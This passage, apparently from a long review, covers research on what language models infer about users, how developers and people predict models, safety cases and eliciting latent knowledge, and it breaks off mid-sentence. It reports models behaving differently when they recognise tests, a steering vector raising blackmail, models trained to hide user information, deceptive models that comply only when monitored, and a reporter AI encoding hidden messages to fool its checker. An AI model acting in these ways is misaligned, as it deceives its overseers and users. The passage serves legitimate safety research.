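The wording of a conversation therefore predicts all four attributes about as well as the model's activations do. The classifier did just as well when given only the invented users' messages. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, accuracy fell to 88 percent for age, 76 percent for gender and 90 percent for socioeconomic status, so it had partly learned GPT-3.5's own style rather than signs of the attributes.

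Chen and colleagues found that their probes were generally more accurate in later layers, and took this as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. Garg's result weakens that argument, because predictions from the raw text alone were as accurate as those from even the best layers.

Garg concludes that the published accuracies don't show whether the language model has a model of its user. The invented users' messages revealed their attributes so clearly that a model with a detailed representation of its user could hardly have scored higher than one without. A fair test needs conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the user's attributes. The steering results are unaffected, because the floor measures what information is available, not whether the model uses it.

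Other probes pass the same test easily. In one experiment, researchers trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones on statements comparing numbers, then tested it on translations from Spanish. The probe was 97 percent accurate, while a wording classifier trained and tested on the same statements did no better than chance.

### Conversations with real people

Real users rarely write to display their age or gender. Neplenbroek and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with language models. The participants had reported their own backgrounds. The researchers showed each conversation to Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model, with its reasoning turned off, and had it choose one option for each attribute. It answered for 7,481 conversations and refused for the rest, most of which were on controversial subjects. The scores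 below are micro-averaged F1, which equals the percentage of correct guesses when the model makes one guess per person.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the most common group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

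Kimi beat the simple rule on only two of the seven attributes. It too often guessed common groups, such as men, native speakers and people aged 18 to 34.

The team also trained probes on two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on people whose conversations were not in the training data. In some later layers, the probes generally did better than random guessing or always guessing the most common group, so the activations carried some information about users. But the highest macro-F1 scores were only about 0.40 with all the groups included and about 0.70 with two groups of equal size.

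These results make it unlikely that models routinely build an accurate demographic profile from one ordinary conversation. The conversations may have contained too few clues, since someone who asks for a soup recipe may reveal nothing about their religion, or the models may have failed to use the clues that were there. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't estimate the best accuracy possible from each conversation. It also used one conversation at a time, whereas a chatbot that remembers months of conversations has much more information about the user.

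### What the model believes about its user

These studies compared models' guesses about users with the truth, but a model's answers depend on its beliefs about the user, even when they are wrong. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tried to extract these beliefs. It studied three open-weight models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and covered 13 user attributes, including education, trust in AI and whether the user is sincerely seeking the truth.

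They began by showing a model a conversation and asking multiple-choice questions about the user. The probabilities that it gave to the options served as its beliefs. They then took the activations at the end of the conversation and compressed them into a list of 128 numbers, v:

v = A h

Here h is the original list of activations, which is 32 times as long, and A is a grid of weights that training adjusts. A second copy of the model received the multiple-choice question but not the conversation. A second grid, B, added the compressed information to that copy's activations:

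new activations = old activations + B v

Training adjusted A and B until the second copy gave nearly the same probabilities as the first. Since the second copy did not receive the conversation, any information it had about the user had to come from the 128 numbers. The team used about 58,000 conversations, some from real chatbot users and some written to get models to misbehave.

Results from Holmov and colleagues support Garg's doubts about artificial conversations. Like an earlier study, they trained ordinary probes on prompts that began with an explicit clue about the user. These probes had macro-F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 when identifying the model's beliefs in natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on that task. Evidently, how a model represents a fact the user has just stated is a poor guide to how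 it represents something it has inferred.

Steering Llama-3.1-8B by changing the 128 numbers switched 78 percent of its answers about the chosen attribute to the intended answer, compared with 21 percent for ordinary steering and 13 percent for a random direction. It also changed 37 percent of answers about the other attributes, so it was not very precise.

This is better evidence for a user model than probe accuracy, since the extracted information affects what the model says about the user. But the multiple-choice questions force the model to guess, and it might never have formed a belief about the user's education without being asked. A baseline that uses only the words of the conversation would help here too, because they may also predict the model's guesses.

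### Tracing a guess about gender

Another way to study a user model is to start from a language model's guess about the user and work backwards to what produced it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, small sets of connected components that together produce a behaviour. Their components were neurons, the individual units inside a layer.

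In their prompts, a user mentions something personal, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and asks for the fact box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about themselves. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, up to the point where the model had to fill in the user's gender. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's choice of word by multiplying the neuron's activation by the effect a small change in that activation would have.

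Some neurons contributed very differently depending on the gender. One in layer 18 accounted for 10.0 percent of the output score on average in the non-binary examples and 1.8 percent in the others. Another language model had earlier linked this neuron to gender identity and pronouns in a written description. The neuron's contribution separated the non-binary examples from the rest almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. One neuron in layer 24 separated the male examples perfectly, while the best neuron for the female examples had an AUC of 0.90.

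The prompts can also cover country of origin, occupation and religion, but Arora and colleagues give detailed results only for gender. They call the dataset relatively contrived, and it requires the model to state a gender it might never otherwise have inferred. For these neurons, they report contributions but no steering test, so the evidence that the neurons control the answer is indirect.

Researchers found that the model they studied doesn't store its inferences about the user at a fixed place in the text, which makes the inferences hard to read. This may be one reason why simple probes do badly on natural conversations. If a user named Elena mentions her rent, the clue about her income might stay with the word "rent" until a question makes it relevant, and a probe at the end of her message would miss it.

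### Answers that change with the user

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested whether earlier conversations affect advice. After each conversation, they added questions about pay, state benefits, medical care, law and politics, 50 on each subject, and recorded three models' answers. In 2025, Kearney and colleagues had used similar questions and found that non-white users received lower salary recommendations and older users received more conservative answers about politics. That study mostly reported the direction of the differences, not their size.

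The differences between groups were small. Where they were statistically significant, the recommended salaries for the two groups furthest apart differed by about $360 a year on average and $571 at most. On the other subjects, these groups got different answers to at most 2.5 of the 50 questions. But the recommended salary could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

The topic of the earlier conversation predicted these differences much better than the user's background did. In a second collection of 26,521 conversations with people in India and the United States, a regression on topics, wording and demographics explained 77.5 percent of the variance in Llama's salary recommendations, and topics were the strongest predictors. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommendations, and those about tight budgets or job searches led to lower ones.

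Gemma's recommendations for two PRISM users from the same demographic group who had discussed the same topic differed by $1,494 on average. The average difference rose to $1,508 when the group differed and to $1,678 when the topic differed. Most of the difference was present even when both matched, so these broad topics, like the demographic groups, leave much of it unexplained.

Topics can still produce differences between groups, because some groups discuss certain topics more than others. Younger people talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. The model doesn't need to infer anyone's age for this to happen. When the researchers added topics to their regressions, the influence of demographic features fell by about 14 percent on average, so topics explain only part of that influence. Some effects are hard to explain.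 For example, people who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor. Telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with the political questions.

A model's inferences about a user's views or intentions may matter more than demographics. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT four opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination that were typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, without naming a party. They supplied these opinions either as standing instructions or through ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats.

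The answers tended to match the politics that the opinions implied. Answers for the Republican user mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while answers for the Democratic user mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. The answers for a user with no stated opinions were most similar to those for the Democratic user with standing instructions. The study can't show how large or common the effect is, because it used only three accounts and one older model, GPT-4o, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next.

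Holmov and colleagues found that changing the intent a model attributed to its user changed whether it refused the same harmful request. A model may therefore help with something dangerous because it wrongly infers that the user means well, or turn away a legitimate researcher because it wrongly infers bad intent.

### What users can see

Users can see some of what a chatbot stores about them. In ChatGPT, they can ask what it remembers and delete saved memories. But Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found that OpenAI's help pages did not explain how ChatGPT selects or combines information from past chats. When they tried to create memories themselves, the results were unpredictable. ChatGPT stored nothing when they repeated four opinions up to ten times, but it saved a detailed note after eight messages in a longer discussion of abortion. It then saved the user's support for diversity programmes after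 a single sentence.

A list of saved memories also leaves out anything the model infers during a conversation but doesn't save. Asking the model is not a reliable way to uncover these inferences. Chatbots may refuse to guess a user's age or say that they can't, and Chen and colleagues point out that models often give convincing but false explanations of their own answers. A study cited by Holmov and colleagues found that leading models change their behaviour according to who they infer the user is, but rarely mention it. Researchers have also trained models to hide information they have about a user.

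Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that sits next to the chat and shows what the model infers about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a percentage for the system's confidence in each. Users can correct an attribute, which steers the model, and see how the answer changes. Nineteen people tried it, 16 of them students or researchers. They liked seeing the model's internal state, and said the dashboard helped them notice biased answers and gave them more control.

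The dashboard depends on the same probes that Garg reanalysed, so a high percentage may reflect the user's wording rather than anything the model has inferred. Chen and colleagues presented it as a prototype that was only approximately correct. The dashboard also needs access to the model's activations, which companies with closed models don't give to users. Without such a tool, a user who is told that there are no direct flights to Hawaii can't tell that the model would have given another user a different answer.

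## The knowledge asymmetry between developers and their models

A knowledge asymmetry exists when a model holds knowledge, including knowledge of people, that its developers cannot read or predict. The user who asked about flights to Hawaii can't see what the chatbot has inferred, and often the company that built it can't either. Ordinary software rarely creates this asymmetry. A programmer who writes a rule that hides expensive flights from poorer customers knows that the rule exists. Developers of a language model choose the training text and the training method, but they don't write the rules the model learns.

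### Three gaps

The asymmetry consists of three gaps. One is that developers don't know what a model has learned about people. For example, a model might have learned from millions of emails that sellers who apologise twice usually accept a lower price. Nobody at the company put this pattern there or would think to look for it.

Developers also can't reliably predict what the model will do. Even if they found the pattern about apologies, they might not know whether the model would use it to push a seller's price down or to write the seller a kinder reply.

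The last gap is a comparison of how well a model predicts people, including its developers, with how well they predict it. The model may be the better predictor, which would matter most if the two sides ever had opposing aims, as in a negotiation or a safety test.

These gaps can occur separately. After thousands of trials, developers may be able to predict that a model will refuse to explain how to build a bomb, without knowing what it has learned about the people who ask. And if the developers and the model are both bad at predicting each other, the model has no advantage, even if the developers know very little about it.

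### The argument

The case for the asymmetry has four premises:

1. Training rewards any knowledge that helps to predict what people write, whether or not developers have thought of it.
2. Training stores this knowledge in billions of weights that nobody can simply read.
3. A good predictor of people need not be like them, so developers can't understand it by asking what they would do in its place.
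4. Tests sample only a small part of a model's behaviour.

If all four are true, developers won't know everything a model has learned about people, and they can't reliably predict what it does with that knowledge. The model would predict developers better than they predict it only if it were also good at predicting people, which is a separate question.

The claim about what training rewards is the safest of the four, because any knowledge that improves a prediction lowers the loss. But models don't learn all such knowledge, since a fact that helps predict one token in ten billion has almost no effect on the loss.

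Researchers can only partly interpret a model's weights. They have traced how a model retrieves what a character believes is in a bottle, and have found directions in model activations that correspond to emotions, but in each case they knew what they were looking for. No existing method lists everything a model has learned about people, so a pattern nobody has thought of could stay hidden.

Developers can choose the data they fine-tune a model on without knowing what the model will learn from it. For example, fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can make it misbehave on many unrelated ones, which is called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that this happens across model families and sizes, and that researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects. The extent of the misalignment is also uncertain, because measurements of it change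 substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

A model's internal activations can help predict these effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' activations on a set of test questions before any narrow fine-tuning and used them to predict how well aligned the models' answers to those questions would be afterwards. Developers may therefore be able to forecast a particular kind of failure without fully understanding the model.

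### Predicting people without being like them

People often predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Whether developers can do this with a model depends on how much the model resembles a person.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2023 that models like GPT are predictors, not imitators. He was responding to the claim that a system trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone can spend an hour revising the lyrics of a rap battle, but a model has to predict each word as it comes. Someone can publish a large number followed by the two primes they multiplied to get it, but a model would have to factor the number to predict the primes. Improving beyond human ability would therefore still lower a model's loss. Yudkowsky concluded that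 because predicting text is a different and harder task than being a human, it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as humans do.

Critics mostly attacked that last step. One reply was that human brains also learn partly by predicting what their senses will receive next. Predicting perfectly what will reach a person's retina is about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly, so the difficulty of perfect prediction can't show that models think differently from people. On this view, the differences come from their data, structure and limitations. Other critics pointed out that no real network will factor enormous numbers internally, and that little can be inferred about what a network learns from what its loss function rewards.

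These replies seem right about the conclusion, but they don't support the claim that Yudkowsky set out to refute. A model's ability isn't limited by the fact that humans wrote its training text. How the model makes its predictions is a separate question, which can't be settled by pointing to the difficulty of the task.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a different argument in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar, each as an individual. This doesn't make her drunk. If it did, she would start to confuse one drunk with another, and her predictions would get worse. Similarly, a person who becomes very good at imitating birds and understanding their psychology doesn't become especially birdlike in daily life.

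Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people predict anger partly by letting part of themselves be angry. This works because all humans have the same basic brain structure, so each can use their own brain as a template for someone else's. A network at the start of training has no such template and has to learn about a great variety of human minds from scratch. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why its best way to predict anger would be to become angry.

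A model can predict a state without being in it, just as an actress can play a drunk while sober. But the states a model represents may still affect its own conduct. For example, a "desperate" vector derived from stories about invented characters made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to blackmail someone.

Developers also face the question of whether they need to predict the model or the characters it produces. The pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators. A physics simulation applies the same laws to a falling stone and an orbiting moon without being either, and a model that has learned how text unfolds can likewise produce many characters without being any of them. A character can be very human even if the process that generates it is not. Marks and colleagues similarly treat the Assistant as a character.

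This gives developers some grounds for optimism. If the Assistant's character determines nearly everything a chatbot does, ordinary knowledge of human character will help predict the chatbot's behaviour. That knowledge would fail where the Assistant's character doesn't determine the behaviour, for example if an unusual prompt brings out a different character. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that anyone who thinks the actress has come to resemble her role bears the burden of proof.

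Experiments show that better prediction can make a model less like a person. People read unexpected words more slowly, so psychologists use models' word probabilities to explain reading times. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, point out that in recent years models have become better at predicting the next word but worse at explaining reading times. They argue that current models predict words much better than readers do because the models have been trained on far more text, remember it better and keep more of the current passage available.

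On other tasks, models and people fail in similar ways. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday reasoning about causes. People were right 71 percent of the time on average. Minor wording changes often caused errors in both groups, and many of the same categories of problem were difficult for both. A developer's intuition might therefore work well for everyday reasoning but badly for other tasks, and the developer may not know where it works without testing.

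### Choosing what to aim for

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared the goals that people and models pursue when free to choose. Most other comparisons set a task and measure performance.

The data came from 175 people who had played a game about alchemy. On each turn, a player chose one of six potions to make, then guessed which ingredients it needed and in what order. The potions took two or four ingredients, and some recipes shared hidden parts. After a practice phase, players had 144 turns to pursue any potion they liked. They then took a surprise test on all six recipes, plus two new ones that they could work out from the others. Players earned nothing extra for learning the recipes.

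Molinaro and colleagues had five models each play a text version 50 times: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, the model fine-tuned on human choices.

People typically learned one recipe after another and then went back over them. They succeeded in making their chosen potion on 40 percent of the free turns, and scored 64 percent on the six familiar recipes in the surprise test. GPT-5 and Qwen tended to find a recipe that worked and repeat it. They succeeded more often than people during the free turns, but their scores dropped sharply in the test. Claude did badly throughout, although it improved a good deal when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves under the same rules.

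Many people also searched for recipes by trying ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, which saved them from having to remember every failed attempt. No model did this to a similar extent. Molinaro and colleagues combined their measures of goal choice into a single distance between players. All five models were significantly further from their closest human match than people were from theirs.

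Gemini was a partial exception. It chose the easier potions and repeated potions about as often as people did, and it also went through them in cycles. But it did nearly perfectly on the familiar recipes in the test, and its scores didn't vary as widely as people's. Asking models to reason first, or to act as the student participants, did little to make them behave more like people overall.

The study has limits. The models date from 2025, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and choosing among six potions is very different from choosing a career. People played on a screen while the models read text, though the conclusions held when GPT-5.4 later played the screen version. The models also made their own choices rather than predicting a person's, so the results don't measure how well they predict people.

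But that makes the study good evidence about how closely models resemble people. A developer would have been wrong to expect GPT-5 to explore because a curious person would. Centaur is the clearest example because it predicts people's next choices well in many experiments, yet chose its own goals quite differently from people.

### What tests miss, and what developers can do

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no harmful answers. A standard rule of thumb gives an upper limit on the true rate, with 95 percent confidence:

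highest plausible rate = 3 / number of tests

The limit here is 3 in 10,000, which would still allow up to 30,000 harmful answers a day in a product that handles 100 million conversations daily. The calculation holds only if later conversations resemble the tested ones.

A person's success on one question is a good sign that they will succeed on a similar one, but this is less true of models. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a small change in phrasing, length or formatting can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake, in ways that are hard to predict. A model can therefore have a high average score and still be hard to use, because the user can't tell where it will fail.

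Models may also behave differently during tests. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models can sometimes recognise a testing environment. Recognising a test may depend on knowledge about people, such as how testers write and what they tend to ask. If a model behaves well only when the prompt looks like a test, adding more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

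Still, developers have advantages that no psychologist has with a human subject. They can copy a model and run it 10,000 times from the same starting point. They can change one word and see what difference it makes, or alter the model's activations halfway through an answer. A chatbot can't copy its users, rerun them or look inside their heads, and its only information about them may be a few paragraphs of text.

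Better models may also be easier to predict in some respects. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), researchers inferred a model's beliefs from some of its responses, then used them to predict other responses, including ones in subject areas and kinds of decision they had held back. More capable models were more coherent across settings, so accurate predictions required less information about each setting. This counts against the idea that developers must fall further behind as models improve, but only for behaviour that follows from beliefs the researchers managed to infer.

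### How well people predict models

Simulatability is the ability to predict a model's outputs from its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions. In forward simulation, someone predicts the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they see the model's answer to a question and its explanation, then predict its answer to an altered version of the question.

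A more basic skill is predicting where a model will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic.

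People generalised from a model's answers in predictable ways. A wrong answer in chemistry made them doubt the model's knowledge of metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy didn't affect their view of its arithmetic. These generalisations led them to misjudge models. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly tracked players' positions in a football match but failed on an almost identical question.

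Vafa and colleagues scored how well such beliefs fitted eight models:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will be correct, and α sets how much it matters to doubt a wrong answer. The person should rely on the model only if b is at least α / (1 + α). This threshold is 50 percent when α is 1 and 99 percent when α is 99, a value that might suit medical advice.

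After the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50 percent threshold (0.569) but worst at the 99 percent threshold (0.379), where the much smaller Alpaca scored best (0.392). GPT-4 answered more questions correctly, but its successes led people to trust it where it failed. The differences at the higher threshold are very small, however, and the beliefs in this comparison came from a statistical model trained on the survey, so nobody directly judged the eight models, all of which are now old.

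In the main experiments of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants each saw 40 questions with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The study used AUC to measure how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they scored 0.59 to 0.60 at telling right answers from wrong ones, barely better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same task. Longer explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. People did better when the wording matched the internal probability, with a phrase such as "I am not sure" accompanying a low-probability answer.

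This gap separates a model from its users more than from its developers. A developer with access to the model's internal probabilities can use them to get the higher score, but the explanations did not include that information.

Predictions of what a model will choose are harder to judge, because there may be no correct answer. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had people make economic decisions about risk, delay, sharing and strategy. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a human user, with a bonus for accuracy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to what GPT-4o actually chose. Participants also tended to predict that GPT-4o would make the same choices they had.

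He and colleagues describe both errors in one formula:

predicted AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × b

The number b is how far the AI's real choice is from the human average. A person who predicts the AI accurately has ρ = 0 and r = 1. A higher ρ means the person projects their own preferences onto the AI more, and a lower r means they assume more strongly that the AI chooses as people in general do. Suppose people invest $50 out of $100 in a risky asset on average and the AI invests $90, so b is 40. Someone who would invest $30, with ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, predicts that the AI will invest 15 + 25 + 10 = $50, which is $40 too low.

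The data ruled out both ρ = 0 and r = 1. Participants with more experience of AI were no more accurate. When He and colleagues repeated the experiment with predictions about other people, participants projected their own preferences to a similar extent but were substantially more accurate. Projecting one's own preferences is a reasonable way to predict another person, but it worked much less well for predicting GPT-4o.

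People don't always expect models to be like them. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had people play a game for money in which each player picks a number and the one closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly, everyone picks zero. People chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people, and those who chose zero cited the models' reasoning ability and, more surprisingly, their willingness to cooperate. People seem to have several rough theories of how models behave and use different ones in different situations.

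Asking models to explain themselves has not solved the problem. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up question. They were right 61.4 percent of the time without an explanation from GPT-4 and 63.4 percent of the time with one. That difference, about 15 answers in 700, could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

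When the follow-up question only swapped "all" for "some" or a similar word, people were right more than 80 percent of the time even without an explanation. When it changed an assumption behind the original question, they were right 36 percent of the time without an explanation and 40 percent with one, both worse than chance. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up, but sometimes misled people with a convincing detail that was irrelevant to it.

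Nearly all of these participants were ordinary users or volunteers, and most of the models are several generations old. The studies show that people's untrained intuitions about models are poor, but leave open how well a developer would do with internal tools and months of experience with one model.

### Who predicts whom better

No published study seems to have measured, on one scale, both how well people predict a model and how well the model predicts people. He and colleagues came closest. They measured how well people predict GPT-4o and each other on the same problems, but not how well GPT-4o predicts people. A fuller study would give developers and a model the same decisions, have each predict the other's choices from the same number of examples, and compare both sets of predictions with a simple baseline, such as the other side's average choice. The developers would need to make their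 predictions twice, with and without their tools.

Until someone runs such a study, the answer depends on what the model is predicting. Models probably predict the behaviour of groups better than ordinary users predict the behaviour of models. GPT-4 predicted the results of American survey experiments as accurately as people's pooled forecasts did, whereas people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were systematically wrong.

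The model's advantage is much more doubtful when it predicts a particular person. Even digital twins given hundreds of a person's answers predicted that individual with low accuracy. Developers, by contrast, usually want to predict one particular model, and they can question it as often as they like.

Models also miss things about people that matter in a contest. In *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), each user played a six-round game with five AI agents that expressed different personality traits. Users could talk with an agent before deciding whether to cooperate or defect. Language models mostly predicted that users would do what they had said they would do. Giving the models the dialogue improved their predictions when users kept their word and made them worse when users broke it. Across all rounds where users had stated a decision, these effects almost cancelled out.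 The predictions also barely varied between agents, although users' behaviour did.

In cooperative games, people and models can each mispredict the other. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people played 50 rounds with either another person or GPT-5, taking turns to describe an abstract figure that the partner had to pick out. Pairs of people formed conventions, as did pairs of GPT-5 copies, but people paired with GPT-5 did not. A shorthand works only if each partner can predict how the other will understand it, so we can't tell from this result whether the people or GPT-5 predicted less accurately.

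The claim that models already predict their developers better than their developers predict them is therefore unproven. The other two gaps are much better supported and would be reasons for caution even if models judged individuals poorly.

### Understanding as a condition of release

If developers can't predict how a model will behave, regulators could require them to show that they can before they release it. Wasil and colleagues propose that developers of high-risk AI should have to give positive evidence that it is safe, as operators of nuclear plants do. Regulators would set a limit for each type of risk, for example 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons.

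Part of the evidence would concern the model's internal workings. Regulators could use simulatability tests to check whether developers can predict the system's behaviour in new situations. They could also give developers a set of models that behave identically on the available inputs, though some follow instructions only when monitored. Developers would have to identify the deceptive models by examining only the models' internals. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no interpretability result that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

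Such tests would measure understanding more directly than a long technical report does but, as with other tests, developers might predict a model correctly in every situation the regulator chose and still be wrong about one it didn't choose. A fair test would need situations that the developers hadn't seen. It would also need a baseline, since developers could score well without any insight by predicting that a model will refuse every dangerous request. Finally, it would have to score developers' predictions. Asking them whether they understand their model would be close to useless, since Hong and Roth's participants felt much more certain after reading GPT-4's explanations.

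Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, focus on the person who approves a release. Companies often support such decisions with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. In the past, producing a good safety case was evidence that somebody understood the system. Barrett and colleagues argue that this no longer holds when teams work under time pressure and AI writes some of the documents, because a text can be coherent without anyone understanding it.

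They would have the decision-maker submit a personal understanding statement covering the decision, how the decision-maker has framed it, the system in its setting and the argument for the system's safety. The decision-maker has to show an ability to explain each of these, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether that matters.

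Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They found that they could apply it, and doing so led them to change the system and its safety argument. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish real understanding from a well-prepared performance. They suggest that if nobody can understand a very advanced system, discovering this may itself be useful to whoever decides on its release.

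## Getting a model to reveal what it has inferred

The simplest way to find out what a model has inferred about someone is to ask it. If Elena tells a chatbot about her late rent and her café shifts, a developer can add a question about her income to the end of the conversation and read the answer.

But the chatbot may refuse to guess her income, as it might refuse to guess her age. Even if it answers, it may have inferred nothing about her income until asked, so the answer may not show what influenced its earlier replies.

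A model may also use different information to answer questions than it uses for the rest of its behaviour. *J-Space* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic gave Claude a passage in Spanish, without naming the language, and asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. Claude named García Márquez. When they replaced its internal representation of Spanish with the one for French, Claude named Victor Hugo instead, but it still wrote good Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The researchers created this mismatch artificially, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

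Models can report some of their internal states correctly. In another of these experiments, researchers added the direction for a concept, such as lightning, to Claude's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Across 100 concepts, Claude named the right one in most trials.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it without having to question the model. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers.

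### The diamond in the vault

Latent knowledge is knowledge that a model has but does not show in its output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to explain why it is hard to train a model to report this knowledge.

An AI system protects a diamond by operating the vault's locks and machinery. It contains a predictor, which predicts what the vault's camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the video would look perfect. But the predictor has to take account of the picture to predict that video correctly, so in some sense it contains the information that the diamond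 is gone.

The obvious solution is to add a reporter, a part that has access to the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in the complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would pass this training:

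direct translator: answer = T(s, q)

human simulator: answer = H(v(s), q)

Here q is the question, s is everything the predictor has inferred, and v(s) is the video it predicts. T answers q by translating s into human terms, while H predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. In simple cases, people believe the truth, so T and H give the same answers and training can't distinguish them. When a thief fools the camera, T answers that the diamond is gone and H answers that it is safe. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, H scores better than T because it reproduces those mistakes.

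Training may favour the simulator over the translator, even though the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues argue that translation gets harder as the predictor's way of representing the world becomes larger and less like ours, while people stay as easy to simulate as before. The problem is probably worse with a language model, because it has already learned a good deal about what people believe, and a reporter built from it could reuse that knowledge.

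The same thing could happen with questions about users. A model that had learned to give the answers its developers considered correct might describe Elena as they would after reading the conversation, and leave out anything that only the model had inferred.

### A remedy that fails in the worst case

The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, one popular idea was to train a second AI to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and to reward the reporter when the guesses were good. The activations contain information about the theft, so a reporter that left the theft out would make them harder to guess and should earn less reward than an honest one.

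The reporter can defeat this by hiding information in its wording. "Yes, the diamond is there" and "The diamond is there, yes" mean the same thing to a person, but the two AIs could use them to encode different activations. The reporter would then earn its reward while telling people only what they already believed.

Developers could remove this channel by allowing only one-word answers. The reporter might then encode information in answers that nobody can check, such as those about what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

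These are worst-case arguments. The Alignment Research Center rejects a method if anyone can describe a plausible situation in which it fails, even if that situation may never arise. A method that fails this standard could still work on real models.

### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried something close to the prize proposal on several Claude models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. One step of training works like this:

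1. The original model, whose weights stay fixed, reads a passage. A program records its activations, h, at one token in one layer.
2. The verbaliser receives h in place of a word in its prompt, and writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and produces its estimate of the activation, ĥ.
4. The program calculates the squared distance between h and ĥ. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance, and rewards the verbaliser for explanations that led to a small one.

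The researchers measured progress with the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

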